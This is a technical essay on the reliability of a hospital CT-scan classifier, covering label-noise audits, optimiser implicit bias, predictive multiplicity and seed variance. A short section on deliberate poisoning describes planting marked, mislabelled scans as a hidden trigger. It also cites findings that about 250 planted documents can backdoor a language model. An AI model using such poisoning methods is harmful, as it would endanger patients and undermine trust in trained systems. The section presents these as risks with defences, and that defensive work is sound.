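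Nagaraj and colleagues measured the effects of label noise on five clinical datasets by treating the existing labels as true and then flipping 5%, 20% or 40% of the positives. On data from 20,334 patients, with 40% flipped, a simple model that ignored the noise had a true error rate of 33.2%. Correcting the loss reduced it to 19.4%. Regret was 19.5% in both cases, but it is little use for judging the method, because a prediction's apparent and actual correctness differ exactly when the label is wrong, whatever the model predicts. The share of predictions that looked right but were wrong is more informative, and it fell from 17.3% to 5.8%.

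Retraining the model on plausible versions of the true labels can show which cases are most at risk. A program flips some recorded labels at random, using the estimated noise rates, and checks that the number of flips is close to the number expected from those rates (within 10% by default). It then trains a new model on the altered labels and repeats the process many times. A case's ambiguity is the share of runs in which the new model's prediction differs from the label assumed in that run. If a scan labelled "not urgent" gets a flag from nearly every retrained model, its ambiguity is close to 1, and someone should look at it again. A high value does not show whether the label or the model is wrong.

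On an intensive-care dataset where 40% of positives had wrong labels, researchers dropped the 20% most ambiguous training cases. The final model's test error was 14.9% lower than when they dropped cases by the model's own probabilities. Ambiguity can also help decide which predictions to withhold. With 20% of positives mislabelled in the same dataset, the researchers used ambiguity to withhold predictions for 40% of cases, and the error rate on the rest was 6.6% lower than when they chose cases by predicted probability. A new patient has no recorded label, so the hospital would have to judge ambiguity by how much the retrained models disagree.

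In these clinical tests, the researchers added the noise and gave the program the correct error rates. In a hospital, the rates are estimates, and errors cluster in certain kinds of scan. If small bleeds are mislabelled much more often than the rate the program uses, it will generate too few plausible datasets in which they are labelled urgent, and it will underestimate ambiguity for the patients who most need a second look.

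### An audit that measures the noise

The hospital or developer can estimate the noise rates by having experts reread a random sample of scans. For example, two radiologists could each read 1,000 scans from the training set. They should not see the recorded label, the classifier's score or each other's readings. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) relabelled objects in four photograph collections and found that people often chose a class more readily when the software had proposed it. The effect was clear for some collections and weak or absent for others, so an auditor cannot assume that a standard correction for it will work.

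The rate of disagreement gives a rough estimate of each reader's error rate. If each reader is wrong on a share e of scans, independently of the other, they disagree on 2e(1 − e) of them, so 9.5% disagreement implies that each is wrong about 5% of the time. Readers' errors are seldom independent, because both are likely to miss a faint bleed, so the true error rate is usually higher than the disagreement implies. A third reader should therefore settle the disagreements and check some of the scans on which the first two agreed, using later scans, surgical notes and the final diagnosis.

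The audit should report r0 and r1 separately, and for different kinds of scan. Suppose it finds that 8 of the 800 non-urgent scans carry the label "urgent", so r0 is 1%, and that the errors on urgent scans fall as follows (invented numbers):

| | Truly urgent scans | Labelled "not urgent" | r1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small bleeds | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| Other urgent findings | 170 | 4 | 2.4% |
| All | 200 | 16 | 8% |

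With the overall rates, the formula moves the threshold only from 0.1 to 0.101, but for small bleeds a threshold of 0.101 corresponds to a true probability of about 15%. The hospital could use a lower threshold for scans with a faint bright area, but correcting the labels of scans that may show small bleeds and retraining the classifier is more reliable. Nagaraj and colleagues also mention noise that differs between groups of patients, for example because of racial bias in diagnosis, so the audit should also compare error rates by patient group.

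Overlooked findings are probably the most common error in such data. In all four collections that Penquitt and colleagues examined, missing objects far outnumbered objects with the wrong class. In COCO, the number of missing objects was 44% of the number originally labelled, compared with 0.7% for wrong classes. Many of the missing objects were small, and the collection's own rules excluded some. Counting only larger objects on which annotators largely agreed reduced the figure for missing objects to 7.3%.

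After checking the random sample, experts can concentrate on the labels most likely to be wrong. The usual method is to train a classifier on part of the data and apply it to the rest, so that its predictions are never compared with labels it may have memorised. Experts then read the scans for which it confidently predicts a different label. In the ImageNet study by Northcutt and colleagues, flagged images were 2.6 times as likely to have a wrong label as other images. But only 11% of images were flagged, and about three-quarters of the errors were among the rest. Targeted reading therefore corrects labels efficiently, but experts need the random sample to estimate how many errors remain. Penquitt and colleagues also report that methods known to perform well on artificial errors had difficulty finding real ones.

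Experts can use a model as an additional reader, provided that people make the final decision. Volkov and colleagues describe a test on difficult ImageNet images where OpenAI's GPT-4o disagreed with trained annotators. The annotators accepted or included the model's answer about half the time and kept their own the other half. The project also showed that label definitions need auditing. The team had expected to write complete guidelines in advance but kept finding cases the guidelines did not cover, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun. A hospital would have similar trouble defining "urgent". Whenever it changed the definition, someone would have to recheck the scans that readers had labelled under the old one.

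The test set deserves the most effort, and Northcutt and colleagues recommend putting the quality of its labels ahead of that of the training labels if the budget cannot cover both. The hospital should therefore have at least two readers examine every test scan, because correcting only the labels that differ from a classifier's predictions would favour that classifier and others like it. If experts still disagree after seeing all the evidence, the hospital should record how they were split instead of forcing a single label, as Penquitt and colleagues did with at least 11 annotators per object. The hospital can do this for its own scans, but it depends on the developer for the error rates in the training labels.

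### Deliberate poisoning

Someone who can change the training data may insert wrong labels on purpose. They could add a small mark to the corner of a few scans with large bleeds and label them "not urgent", so that the classifier learns to label any scan with the mark "not urgent". Ordinary test scans do not contain the mark, so measured accuracy would hardly change. A random audit could easily miss the altered scans too. If ten of 10,000 training scans are altered, a random sample of 300 contains none of them about 74% of the time.

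An attack may need surprisingly few examples. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents were enough to give a language model a hidden trigger. About the same number worked for models with 600 million and 13 billion weights, even though the larger models had learned from far more text. Image classifiers may behave differently, but it isn't safe to assume that a large training set dilutes a few bad examples. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the original scans and reports, logging who changes each label, and comparing the final training set with the originals before every training run.

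## How the optimiser selects one model among many

Even if the developer has corrected the labels and checked the training set against the original scans, many sets of weights would still reproduce every label. The optimiser partly determines which set training produces. Developers often choose an optimiser because it is fast, but two optimisers that reach the same training loss can produce classifiers that flag different patients.

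### The update rules

Let w be the weights, g the gradient of the loss and η the learning rate. Gradient descent makes the step

new w = w − η × g

If the gradient g comes from a small batch of examples instead of the whole training set, the method is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. Developers often add momentum, which replaces g with a running average of recent gradients.

Adam, the usual default in deep learning, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

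m = β1 × old m + (1 − β1) × g

v = β2 × old v + (1 − β2) × g²

new w = w − η × m / (√v + ε)

The constants β1 and β2, often 0.9 and 0.999, set how slowly old gradients fade. Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, so the software divides m by 1 − β1^t and v by 1 − β2^t at step t before using them. The tiny stability constant ε prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v makes the steps about as large for weights with small gradients as for weights with large gradients. Without the averaging and ε, the method is sign descent, in which the fraction is g/|g|, which is +1 or −1, and every weight moves by exactly η.

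Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats the weights of a layer as a matrix. It averages the gradient matrices with momentum and splits the result M into independent patterns by a standard decomposition, M = U × S × Vᵀ, where S holds the strength of each pattern. It then drops S, so that all patterns count equally:

new W = W − η × U × Vᵀ

For example, suppose the gradient matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to these numbers. Sign descent uses the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) instead, and Muon without momentum uses U × Vᵀ, which has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). In practice, Muon software approximates U × Vᵀ and uses Adam for weights that do not form a matrix.

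### Two weights and one training point

A model with two weights can show the effect. Its score is w1 × x1 + w2 × x2, and it predicts the positive class when the score is above zero. The only training point is x = (2, 1) with target +1. Both weights start at zero, and the loss is half the squared error, so the gradient is (score − 1) × (2, 1).

With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step of gradient descent takes the weights to (0.2, 0.1) and the score to 0.5. The second takes them to (0.3, 0.15) and the score to 0.75. The error halves at every step, so the weights approach (0.4, 0.2). Their ratio stays 2 to 1 because every gradient is a multiple of the training point.

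Sign descent raises both weights by the same amount while the score is below 1. The score is then three times their common value, so small steps that shrink towards the end bring the weights to (1/3, 1/3). Both models have zero loss, but they assign the new point (−1, 1.5) to opposite classes, because the first model's score is −0.4 + 0.3 = −0.1 and the second's is −1/3 + 1/2 = +1/6.

Adam with its averaging, but without ε, also ends at (1/3, 1/3). The first weight's gradient is always twice the second's, so its m and √v are also twice as large, and the factor of two cancels when Adam divides m by √v. The result follows from a lemma in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017), which covers a wider class of problems. Muon only rescales the gradient here, because a matrix with one row has only one pattern. With shrinking steps,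 it ends at (0.4, 0.2), as gradient descent does.

All the zero-loss models lie on the line 2 × w1 + w2 = 1, and (0.4, 0.2) is the point on it nearest to the start. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, show that gradient descent on any linear model with squared loss ends at the zero-loss model nearest to its start, whatever the step size or batch size, as long as training reaches zero loss. The starting weights do affect the result. From (0, 0.5), gradient descent ends at (0.2, 0.6), which gives the new point a score of +0.7 and therefore the same class as Adam's model does.

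Sign descent ends at the zero-loss model whose largest weight is as small as possible, but this pattern does not hold for all problems. Gunasekar and colleagues give an example with three weights in which the end point of a related method depends on the step size. Even with infinitely small steps, the method does not reach the solution that the pattern would suggest.

Wilson and colleagues also construct a problem in which Adam labels every new case positive, while gradient descent gets every new case right. The first input equals the true class, +1 or −1. Two more inputs always equal 1, and each training example also has some inputs of its own that appear nowhere else. Adam gives all these inputs weights of equal size, so a new case gets a score proportional to its class plus 2, which is positive for both classes (3 or 1). Gradient descent avoids this error by giving more weight to the first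 input. A scan classifier could have a mild version of this problem if many training scans each contained some detail peculiar to one patient.

### Margins on separable data

Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, which never quite reaches zero. If a linear rule separates the two classes perfectly, doubling its weights makes every score more extreme and lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit. Their proportions can still settle, and these determine which class the model considers more likely. Theorists describe the proportions by the margin:

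margin = smallest value of (label × w·x) in the training set / size of w

Here w·x is the weighted sum of the inputs and the label is +1 or −1. If the size of w is measured by its Euclidean length, the margin is the straight-line distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training case. If it is measured by the largest single weight, called the max-norm, the margin is the smallest change, summed over all inputs, that would move a training case to the boundary. In the two-weight example, weights in the proportion 2 to 1 give a Euclidean margin of 2.24 and a max-norm margin of 2.5. Equal weights give 2.12 and 3, so each optimiser ends at the model that is best by one of the two measures.

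The table summarises what theorists have proved for linear models, separable classes and, for all methods other than gradient descent, learning rates that fall during training:

| Optimiser | Margin it approaches |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent, or SGD with any batch size | Euclidean |
| Sign descent | Max-norm |
| Adam on the whole training set, without ε | Max-norm |
| Adam on the whole training set, with ε | Nearly max-norm at first, Euclidean much later |
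| Adam with one example per step, without ε | Depends on the data |
| Spectral descent (Muon's rule without momentum), several classes | Spectral norm (the strength of the strongest pattern in the weight matrix) |

Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, prove the results for sign descent, Adam without ε and spectral descent with any number of classes. They credit the result for gradient descent to Daniel Soudry and colleagues. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) mentions a matching result for Muon itself. Training approaches some of these limits very slowly. With gradient descent, the gap from the final proportions shrinks as 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it.

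Adam's ε defaults to 10^−8 in PyTorch, a widely used software library. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, work out when so small a value matters. While the gradients are much larger than ε, Adam behaves like sign descent and nearly maximises the max-norm margin. Once they are much smaller, √v hardly affects the denominator and Adam behaves like gradient descent. If the learning rate falls as 1/√t, this change comes after a number of steps that grows with the square of log(1/ε). The classifier changes much later, because its weights are already large and further training moves them slowly. A given improvement in the Euclidean margin takes a number of steps that grows as a power of 1/ε. This late change can make predictions on new cases better or worse even though the training error has long been zero, so the classifier's decisions depend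 on when the developer stops training.

Batch size also affects which margin Adam approaches. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) uses four training points that include (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 2, −2). Within each point, all the inputs have the same magnitude, so when Adam sees one point at a time, √v is the same for every weight and dividing by it does not change the direction of the step. Adam then approaches the Euclidean margin, whereas it approaches the max-norm margin when it sees all four points at once. Sign descent with momentum close to 1 keeps its max-norm margin at any batch size.

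With deeper networks, even a fixed optimiser and batch size may not correspond to any one margin. *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) studies Adam without ε on linear networks of several layers. With a constant learning rate and more than two layers, the running averages of squared gradients settle into proportions that depend on the starting weights and the earlier course of training. Adam then acts like gradient descent with a separate learning rate for each weight. Gronich and Vardi prove that no single convex measure of size, such as the Euclidean length or the max-norm, describes all the end points.

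A network that reads head CTs has nonlinear layers, and its developer stops training long before these limits. The theory therefore cannot predict which patients a change of optimiser would affect. But it shows that the learning-rate schedule, batch size, ε, starting weights and stopping point can all change the trained model, even when the model reproduces every training label.

### Models with the same error and different predictions

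Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026), in *Same Error, Different Function*, used real data to measure the optimiser's effect. They trained models to forecast how much large American companies' share prices would fluctuate the next day, so the models output a number rather than a class. They combined four network architectures with SGD, Adam and Muon, tuned each of the twelve pairs separately and trained each with 13 random seeds. On 564,795 held-out observations, 59 of the 66 comparisons between pairs showed no statistically clear difference in average error.

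The individual predictions differed much more. In a further test, the researchers trained every pair from three sets of starting weights shared by the optimisers, with the data in the same order. In eleven of twelve comparisons, the typical difference between two optimisers' predictions was 1.3 to 7.8 times that between runs of one optimiser from different starting weights, even with the more variable optimiser as the baseline. The exception was Adam against Muon on a transformer, the architecture behind language models, where the two differences were equal. For the simplest network, SGD and Adam had almost exactly the same average error, 0.627, but their predictions typically differed by 0.059.

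The figure of 7.8 exaggerates how much changing the optimiser adds to the differences that ordinary retraining produces. It comes from the simplest network, where models trained with Adam and Muon differed in their predictions by 0.055. Retraining with the same optimiser produced a difference of only 0.007, partly because all the runs saw the data in the same order. In the main experiment, where the seed also changed the order, two Adam runs differed by 0.040 and the Adam and Muon runs still differed by about 0.054, a ratio of 1.35. Only four of the twelve such ratios in the main experiment were clearly above 1. Each optimiser also had its own learning rate, training length and weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero), so these comparisons are between whole training recipes.

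The differences still affected decisions. When the researchers used two of the models to sort shares into portfolios, the portfolios had nearly equal returns relative to risk, but one replaced 16.3% of its holdings each day and the other 10.5%. This calculation included years the models had trained on.

### Flat and sharp minima in classifiers

In *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, Yu and Morozov (2026) compare two optimisers, SGD and L-BFGS. They trained three kinds of network to recognise handwritten digits, and a fourth to compress and reconstruct the images. SGD used 64 images per step. L-BFGS estimates the curvature of the loss from recent gradients and uses it to choose a direction. Their version used the whole training set at every step and searched for the best step length.

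Researchers have studied what kind of minimum each optimiser finds. Small changes to the weights raise the loss much less at a flat minimum than at a sharp one. Many researchers associate flat minima with better results on new data, and SGD with small batches often ends in flatter places, partly because of the learning rate. Near a minimum with curvature h, a step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − ηh. In the two-weight example h is 2² + 1² = 5, so a learning rate of 0.1 halves the distance. A learning rate of 0.5 multiplies it by −1.5, so the weights overshoot the minimum and end up further away at every step. Gradient descent therefore cannot settle where the curvature exceeds 2/η.

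Yu and Morozov started each optimiser, SGD and L-BFGS, from 75 random sets of weights and kept the 48 results with the lowest training loss. When they stopped training at the lowest test loss, the two optimisers did about equally well on the test images. When training continued, L-BFGS reached a much lower training loss, but its test loss rose sharply for all three classifiers. They then searched for the easiest path between pairs of trained models and recorded the highest loss along it, called the barrier. For the classifiers, barriers were higher between L-BFGS models than between SGD models, even with early stopping. The L-BFGS weights were also more spread out.

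This is good evidence that classifiers with similar test loss can lie in different regions, but it does not show that using curvature caused the difference, since SGD also had the noise of small batches. The researchers chose the stopping point on the test set, so the test losses somewhat understate the loss on new data. They compared weights and losses but did not count how many digits the two groups of models would label differently.

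Sharpness is a doubtful measure because the same classifier can be flat or sharp depending on how its weights are written. For example, a network that multiplies a positive input by 1 in each of its two layers gives the same output as one that multiplies it by 10 and then by 0.1. But adding 0.1 to the second weight raises the output by 10% in the first network and by 100% in the other. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues mention the dispute over sharpness in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025), and argue that researchers should look beyond average accuracy to other properties of the trained model.

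### Forgetting earlier cases

One such property is how much a classifier forgets when training continues on new data. This would matter if the developer fine-tuned the hospital's classifier on scans from a new scanner without including the old scans.

Pascanu and colleagues trained small networks on three versions of the handwritten digits in turn, each with the pixels shuffled differently. They compared SGD and a common variant of Adam with Shampoo, an optimiser that also takes account of how a change in one weight affects the gradients of others. They tuned each optimiser separately and, in each of ten repetitions, started all three from the same weights. After training on all three versions, the Shampoo networks had the best average accuracy across them. Because the researchers had stopped training on each version at its best test result, they attribute this advantage to less forgetting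 of the earlier versions.

In a second experiment, the network was trained on the digits 0 and 1, then only on 2 and 3, and so on. After the last pair, the network trained with Adam was highly accurate only on that pair, and lowering Adam's learning rate did not help. The network trained with Shampoo kept more of its accuracy on earlier pairs. Its internal representations of different digits overlapped less, which may explain why learning new digits interfered less with earlier ones.

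Pascanu and colleagues describe these small tests as closer to thought experiments than to recommendations of a method, so a hospital should not expect Shampoo to solve the problem on CT scans. Whichever optimiser is used, the hospital can ask the developer to rerun a fixed set of old scans after every round of fine-tuning.

### Equal loss does not guarantee stability

Two models with the same loss can also react differently to tiny changes in a scan. Suppose a classifier has one input, x, which is 1 for every urgent scan and 0 for every other scan. One rule flags a scan if x − 1 is at least zero, and another if x − 0.5 is at least zero. Both classify these scans correctly. But if noise lowers x to 0.999 for an urgent scan, the first rule misses it and the second still flags it. Multiplying both expressions by 0.001 changes none of these decisions, but the constants become −0.001 and −0.0005,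 so the two models now have almost identical weights.

In *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning*, Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues (2023) prove a general theorem about networks with at least two layers, a sufficiently wide first layer and a final step that outputs 0 or 1. For a large family of data distributions, at least one such network classifies all the training and test cases correctly but is unstable on nearly half of those cases. With 10,000 cases, their formula gives a chance of more than 99.9% that at least 4,800 are unstable. If the input has many dimensions, almost any small random change to an unstable case flips its class.

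Another network with the same architecture also has zero loss on the same data, but no change of this size affects it. In some of these pairs, the weights of the stable and unstable networks are arbitrarily close together. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that training which only minimises the loss may not distinguish between them, and that keeping the weights small does not solve the problem.

The theorem establishes that both networks exist, but not which of them SGD or Adam would find. Its proof places data exactly on the decision boundary and uses a loss that depends only on the final 0 or 1. Cross-entropy would distinguish the two rules in the one-input example, because a scan on the boundary gets a score of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.69. An optimiser that increases the margin would also move the boundary away from that scan. Still, the theorem means that a perfect test result cannot replace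 a test with small changes to the input, such as added grain. That test can also miss instability, since Bastounis and colleagues prove that a network can be stable on all the available data and unstable on a later case.

### Whether data and tuning matter more

Most of the evidence suggests that better data and careful tuning improve a classifier's average accuracy more than a change of optimiser does. The optimisers compared by Cortesi and colleagues and by Yu and Morozov ended with similar test errors. By contrast, the pneumonia detector did clearly worse at a new hospital, and wrong labels nearly halved the accuracy of the bowel-tissue classifier. In the volatility study, a simple linear formula that used averages over weeks and months had a lower error than any of the twelve combinations of network and optimiser.

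More data can remove the optimiser's influence. If we add the point (−1, 1.5) with target −1 to the two-weight model's training set, only the weights (0.625, −0.25) have zero loss, so any optimiser that reaches zero loss ends there.

Tuning can also change the model almost as much as switching optimisers. Wilson and colleagues found that SGD generalised better than Adam on their tasks, but that tuning Adam's learning rate improved its results in every case. Cortesi and colleagues continued training a simple SGD-trained network with a learning rate ten times smaller. The largest curvature of the loss rose from about 29 to 85 and the training loss kept falling, so the original learning rate had kept the network in a flatter region. The network's predictions differed by 0.055 from those of a network continued at the old rate, nearly as much as the 0.059 difference between SGD and Adam. Networks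 trained with Adam or Muon responded less consistently.

Extra data determine a classifier's decisions only for cases like those in the data. The few training scans of patients over 80 from scanner maker B, for example, cannot determine how a large network classifies that group's scans. Cortesi and colleagues still found different predictions after tuning every combination, so tuning does not determine the decisions either. Pascanu and colleagues note that a developer who fine-tunes a finished network often cannot change its architecture but can still change the optimiser. The sensible order is to improve the data first, then tune, then check whether the remaining choices affect patients.

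### What to record and compare

The developer should treat the optimiser and its settings as one recipe, and keep enough detail to repeat it:

| Choice | What to record | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Software version, momentum or β1 and β2, ε, weight decay, starting weights | Candidates with equal effort spent on tuning each |
| Learning rate | First value and full schedule | A range wide enough that the best value is not at either end |
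| Batch size | Examples per step and their order | Several sizes, with the learning rate tuned again for each |
| Stopping point | The rule, the data used for it and the saved weights | Decisions at several points around the chosen one |

The developer should make all these comparisons on the validation set, using the hospital's threshold and costs, and look at individual decisions as well as totals.

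Suppose the developer trains one model with SGD and another with Adam, then tests both on 10,000 validation scans, 200 of them urgent (the numbers are invented). A missed urgent scan counts nine times as much as a false alarm. The SGD model misses 20 urgent scans and raises 490 false alarms, for a weighted total of 20 × 9 + 490 = 670. The Adam model misses 22 and raises 472, which also gives 670. But the two models disagree on 260 scans, including 16 urgent ones, of which the SGD model catches nine and the Adam model the other seven.

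The developer should first compare the 260 disagreements with the number between two SGD runs that differ only in their seed. If that number is 250, the change of optimiser adds little to the effect of chance, but if it is 60, the optimiser matters. A radiologist should then look at the 16 urgent scans. If most of the nine that only SGD catches show small bleeds on maker B's scanners, the hospital has a reason to prefer the SGD version, although it should collect more such scans before relying on a difference of so few cases.

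## Retraining to find decisions that depend on chance

Two classifiers trained with the same optimiser and data can still classify a scan differently if their random seeds differ. Because the seed has nothing to do with the patient, a hospital has little reason to rely on a decision that a new seed could easily reverse, however accurate the classifier is on average. Researchers use the term predictive multiplicity when equally accurate models decide the same case differently. A developer can measure it by training the classifier many times with different seeds.

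### The procedure

The developer keeps the data, architecture, loss and optimiser settings fixed and trains, say, 30 models, each with a different seed. Repeating one run with the same seed shows how much variation comes from hardware and software. The developer then recalibrates every model in the same way so that a threshold of 0.1 means the same thing for each.

Next, the developer tests all the models on the same held-out scans and drops any that are clearly worse. McNemar's test compares two models using only the scans on which exactly one of them is right. Suppose there are 60 such scans and the first model is right on 35. This could easily be luck, since 60 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. They give a split at least as uneven as 42 to 18 only about 0.3% of the time, so with that result the developer could drop the second model. The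 test treats all errors as equally bad, so the developer should also compare the models' total errors, weighted by how bad each error is.

The remaining models are a sample of the Rashomon set, the set of all models that perform about equally well. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime, and the statistician Leo Breiman applied it to models in 2001. For each scan, the developer records how many of the models flag it. Suppose that 18 of 30 models flag the scan that the hospital's classifier scored at 0.14. The conflict ratio is the share of models in the minority, here 12 of 30, or 0.4. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (Cooper, 2024) uses a related measure, self-consistency, to identify effectively arbitrary decisions. Self-consistency is the chance that two training runs agree, here 1 − 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 52%.

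The developer should record the scores as well as the flags. If the 30 scores for a scan all lie between 0.08 and 0.13, the flags differ but the models' estimates for the patient are similar, and a wrong decision so close to the threshold does little harm. If some models give a scan 0.02 and others 0.6, the choice of seed could do serious harm.

### How many runs it takes

A few runs can easily miss an unstable decision. If a scan changes class in 10% of runs, the chance that five runs all agree is 0.9^5, or 59%. The table gives the chance of unanimity for other cases:

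| Share of runs that give the less common decision | 5 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 74% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 4% |
| 30% | 17% | 3% | Under 0.01% |

If 30 retraining runs all give the same decision, the developer can be 95% confident that at most about 10% of such runs would give a different one. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 unanimous runs.

Changing the training data as well as the seed can reveal more conflict between models' decisions. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial data in which half the cases came from a region where the two classes overlapped completely. When they trained 10,000 decision trees on the same examples, varying only the seed and settings, the trees mostly agreed even in that region. 200 trees revealed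 much more of the conflict when each was trained on its own bootstrap sample, drawn at random from the original data with repeats allowed.

A bootstrap sample as large as the original training set leaves out about 37% of the examples. In the hospital's case, each run would miss on average about two of the five urgent training scans that were taken of patients over 80 on maker B's scanners. If decisions about such patients change from run to run, they depend on very few examples.

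Using different kinds of model can also help more than adding runs. *Predictive Multiplicity in Cell-Fate Assignment* (2026), a study of software that predicts how cells develop, found more multiplicity with 12 runs of one algorithm than with 24 runs of another.

### When disagreement equals error

Suppose two models each misclassify 8% of scans. If they make the same errors, they never disagree. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 2 × 0.08 × 0.92, or about 15% of scans. If their errors never coincide, they disagree on 16%, the maximum.

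The disagreement rate is often close to the error rate. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, trained pairs of image classifiers on the same data with different starting weights or a different order of examples. The test error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate, even in tests where more than half the answers were wrong. This would let a developer estimate the error rate on unlabelled scans.

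Jiang and colleagues prove that, on average, two runs disagree as often as a single run is wrong, if the votes of many runs are calibrated. For example, if 70% of runs flag a scan as urgent, two runs disagree about it with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%. Calibration means that 70% of such scans are truly urgent. A run therefore misses an urgent scan with probability 0.7 × 0.3 and raises a false alarm with probability 0.3 × 0.7, which gives an error rate of 42%.

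The equality fails when the votes are not calibrated. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, found that calibration can get worse as disagreement grows, which is when a developer most needs the estimate. Checking calibration on new data also requires labels, which the method was meant to avoid. The hospital's threshold of 0.1 makes the votes uncalibrated by design. Every run may flag a group of scans of which only 30% are urgent, so the runs agree on every scan in the group even though 70% of the flags are false alarms.

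### Why one changed weight is enough

A new seed changes all the random starting weights, but a far smaller change can also lead training towards a different solution. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a small image network up to a chosen step, copied it and slightly altered the copy. They then trained both networks on the same examples in the same order, so that only the alteration could make them differ. They measured the barrier between the trained networks along the straight line from one set of weights to the other.

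At the start of training, altering a single weight was enough to produce a barrier. After only 0.5% of the training steps, alterations of the same size had much less effect. Halfway through, only very large alterations, about a tenth of the size of the starting weights, produced a barrier. Two networks can have different weights and still compute the same function, for example if two units in a layer have swapped places. But reordering the units to match did not lower the barriers, which suggests that the networks had learned different functions.

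A tiny change in a starting weight might alter how a network fits a scan. For example, suppose a unit outputs max(0, w) for a certain scan. If w starts at 0.001, the output is positive and the scan's gradient can change w, but if w starts at −0.001, the output and gradient are zero, so the scan has no effect on w. Other units must then fit the scan, and may do so differently.

Wider and shallower networks, larger batches and a slower initial increase in the learning rate all made training more stable, but none of the combinations tested removed the instability at the start of training. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable, which helps hospitals because most medical classifiers start from pretrained weights. But on two of five tasks, the version of the language model BERT with the most pretraining was the least stable. Developers also usually give a pretrained network a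 new last layer with random weights, so some chance remains.

### Steady totals and unsteady cases

Training many models and keeping the best one usually gains little, as Jordan (2023) shows in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*. Jordan trained a standard network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The average accuracy was 94.42%, but some runs reached more than 95%. He then split the test set in half. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were on average only 0.02 percentage points better than the other runs on the second half. Their advantage was almost entirely specific to the images in the first half.

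The same experiment shows that individual decisions can still depend on chance. One test image was classified correctly in 36.2% of the runs, and another in 60.7%. Both were classified correctly in 21.8% of the runs, close to the 22.0% expected if the errors were independent. Errors on different images were generally nearly independent, so they largely averaged out in each run's total number of errors.

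Suppose a test set of 10,000 scans contains 400 that each run has an even chance of getting right. The expected number of errors among them is 200, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 10. Chance therefore changes the overall accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points, but any two runs disagree on about 200 scans. Jordan's result is a good reason to stop searching for a lucky seed, but the classifier's decisions for patients whose scans are among the 400 still depend on chance.

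Jordan also found exceptions where seeds do affect real accuracy, including brief training, unstable fine-tuning of a large language model, and testing on data that differ from the training data.

### Seeds and performance under changed conditions

A 2020 study of underspecification by D'Amour and colleagues found that models trained identically except for their random seeds can differ much more on changed data than on ordinary test data. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different seeds. The standard deviation of the copies' accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones, and results on the ordinary photographs did not predict which copies would cope best with pixelation. Two copies disagreed on 16% of the ordinary test set and on 51% of a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.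 These results suggest that shortcuts in the training data are not the only reason models fail in new places, because if they were, identically trained models should fail in the same way.

The researchers found similar effects in other classifiers and in language models. Accuracy varied little across 100 versions of a language model that rates how similar two sentences are. But the correlation between the models' gender associations for occupations and the real share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Ten models that classify skin conditions varied in accuracy on one skin type by more than chance would easily explain, although the researchers call this result exploratory.

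Seeds can also greatly affect how well a classifier withstands small changes to its input. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits and ten to detect frost in photographs of Mars. They then ran a verification program on 100 images per network to try to prove that no change below a certain size could alter the predicted class. A network's certified robustness is the share of images for which the program found such a proof.

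Networks with almost identical accuracy clearly differed in what the program could prove about them. The digit networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points, while their certified robustness averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. For the Mars networks, the standard deviations were 0.198 points for accuracy and up to 11.8 points for robustness. These robustness spreads are the largest among the sizes of change tested. A missing proof does not mean that an image is fragile, because the program stopped after five minutes.

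Le and Cao doubt that Jordan's reassurance about accuracy extends to robustness, and their test supports them. When they split the 100 images in half, the digit networks' results on the two halves had a correlation of at least 0.96, so some seeds did produce more robust networks. For the Mars networks, the correlation was as low as 0.31. Le and Cao advise against choosing a seed for its robustness, which seems too strict for the digits but sensible for Mars. If the hospital's developer compares seeds on scans with added grain, it should check that the most robust one also does best on new scans.

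### Fifty versions of each medical classifier

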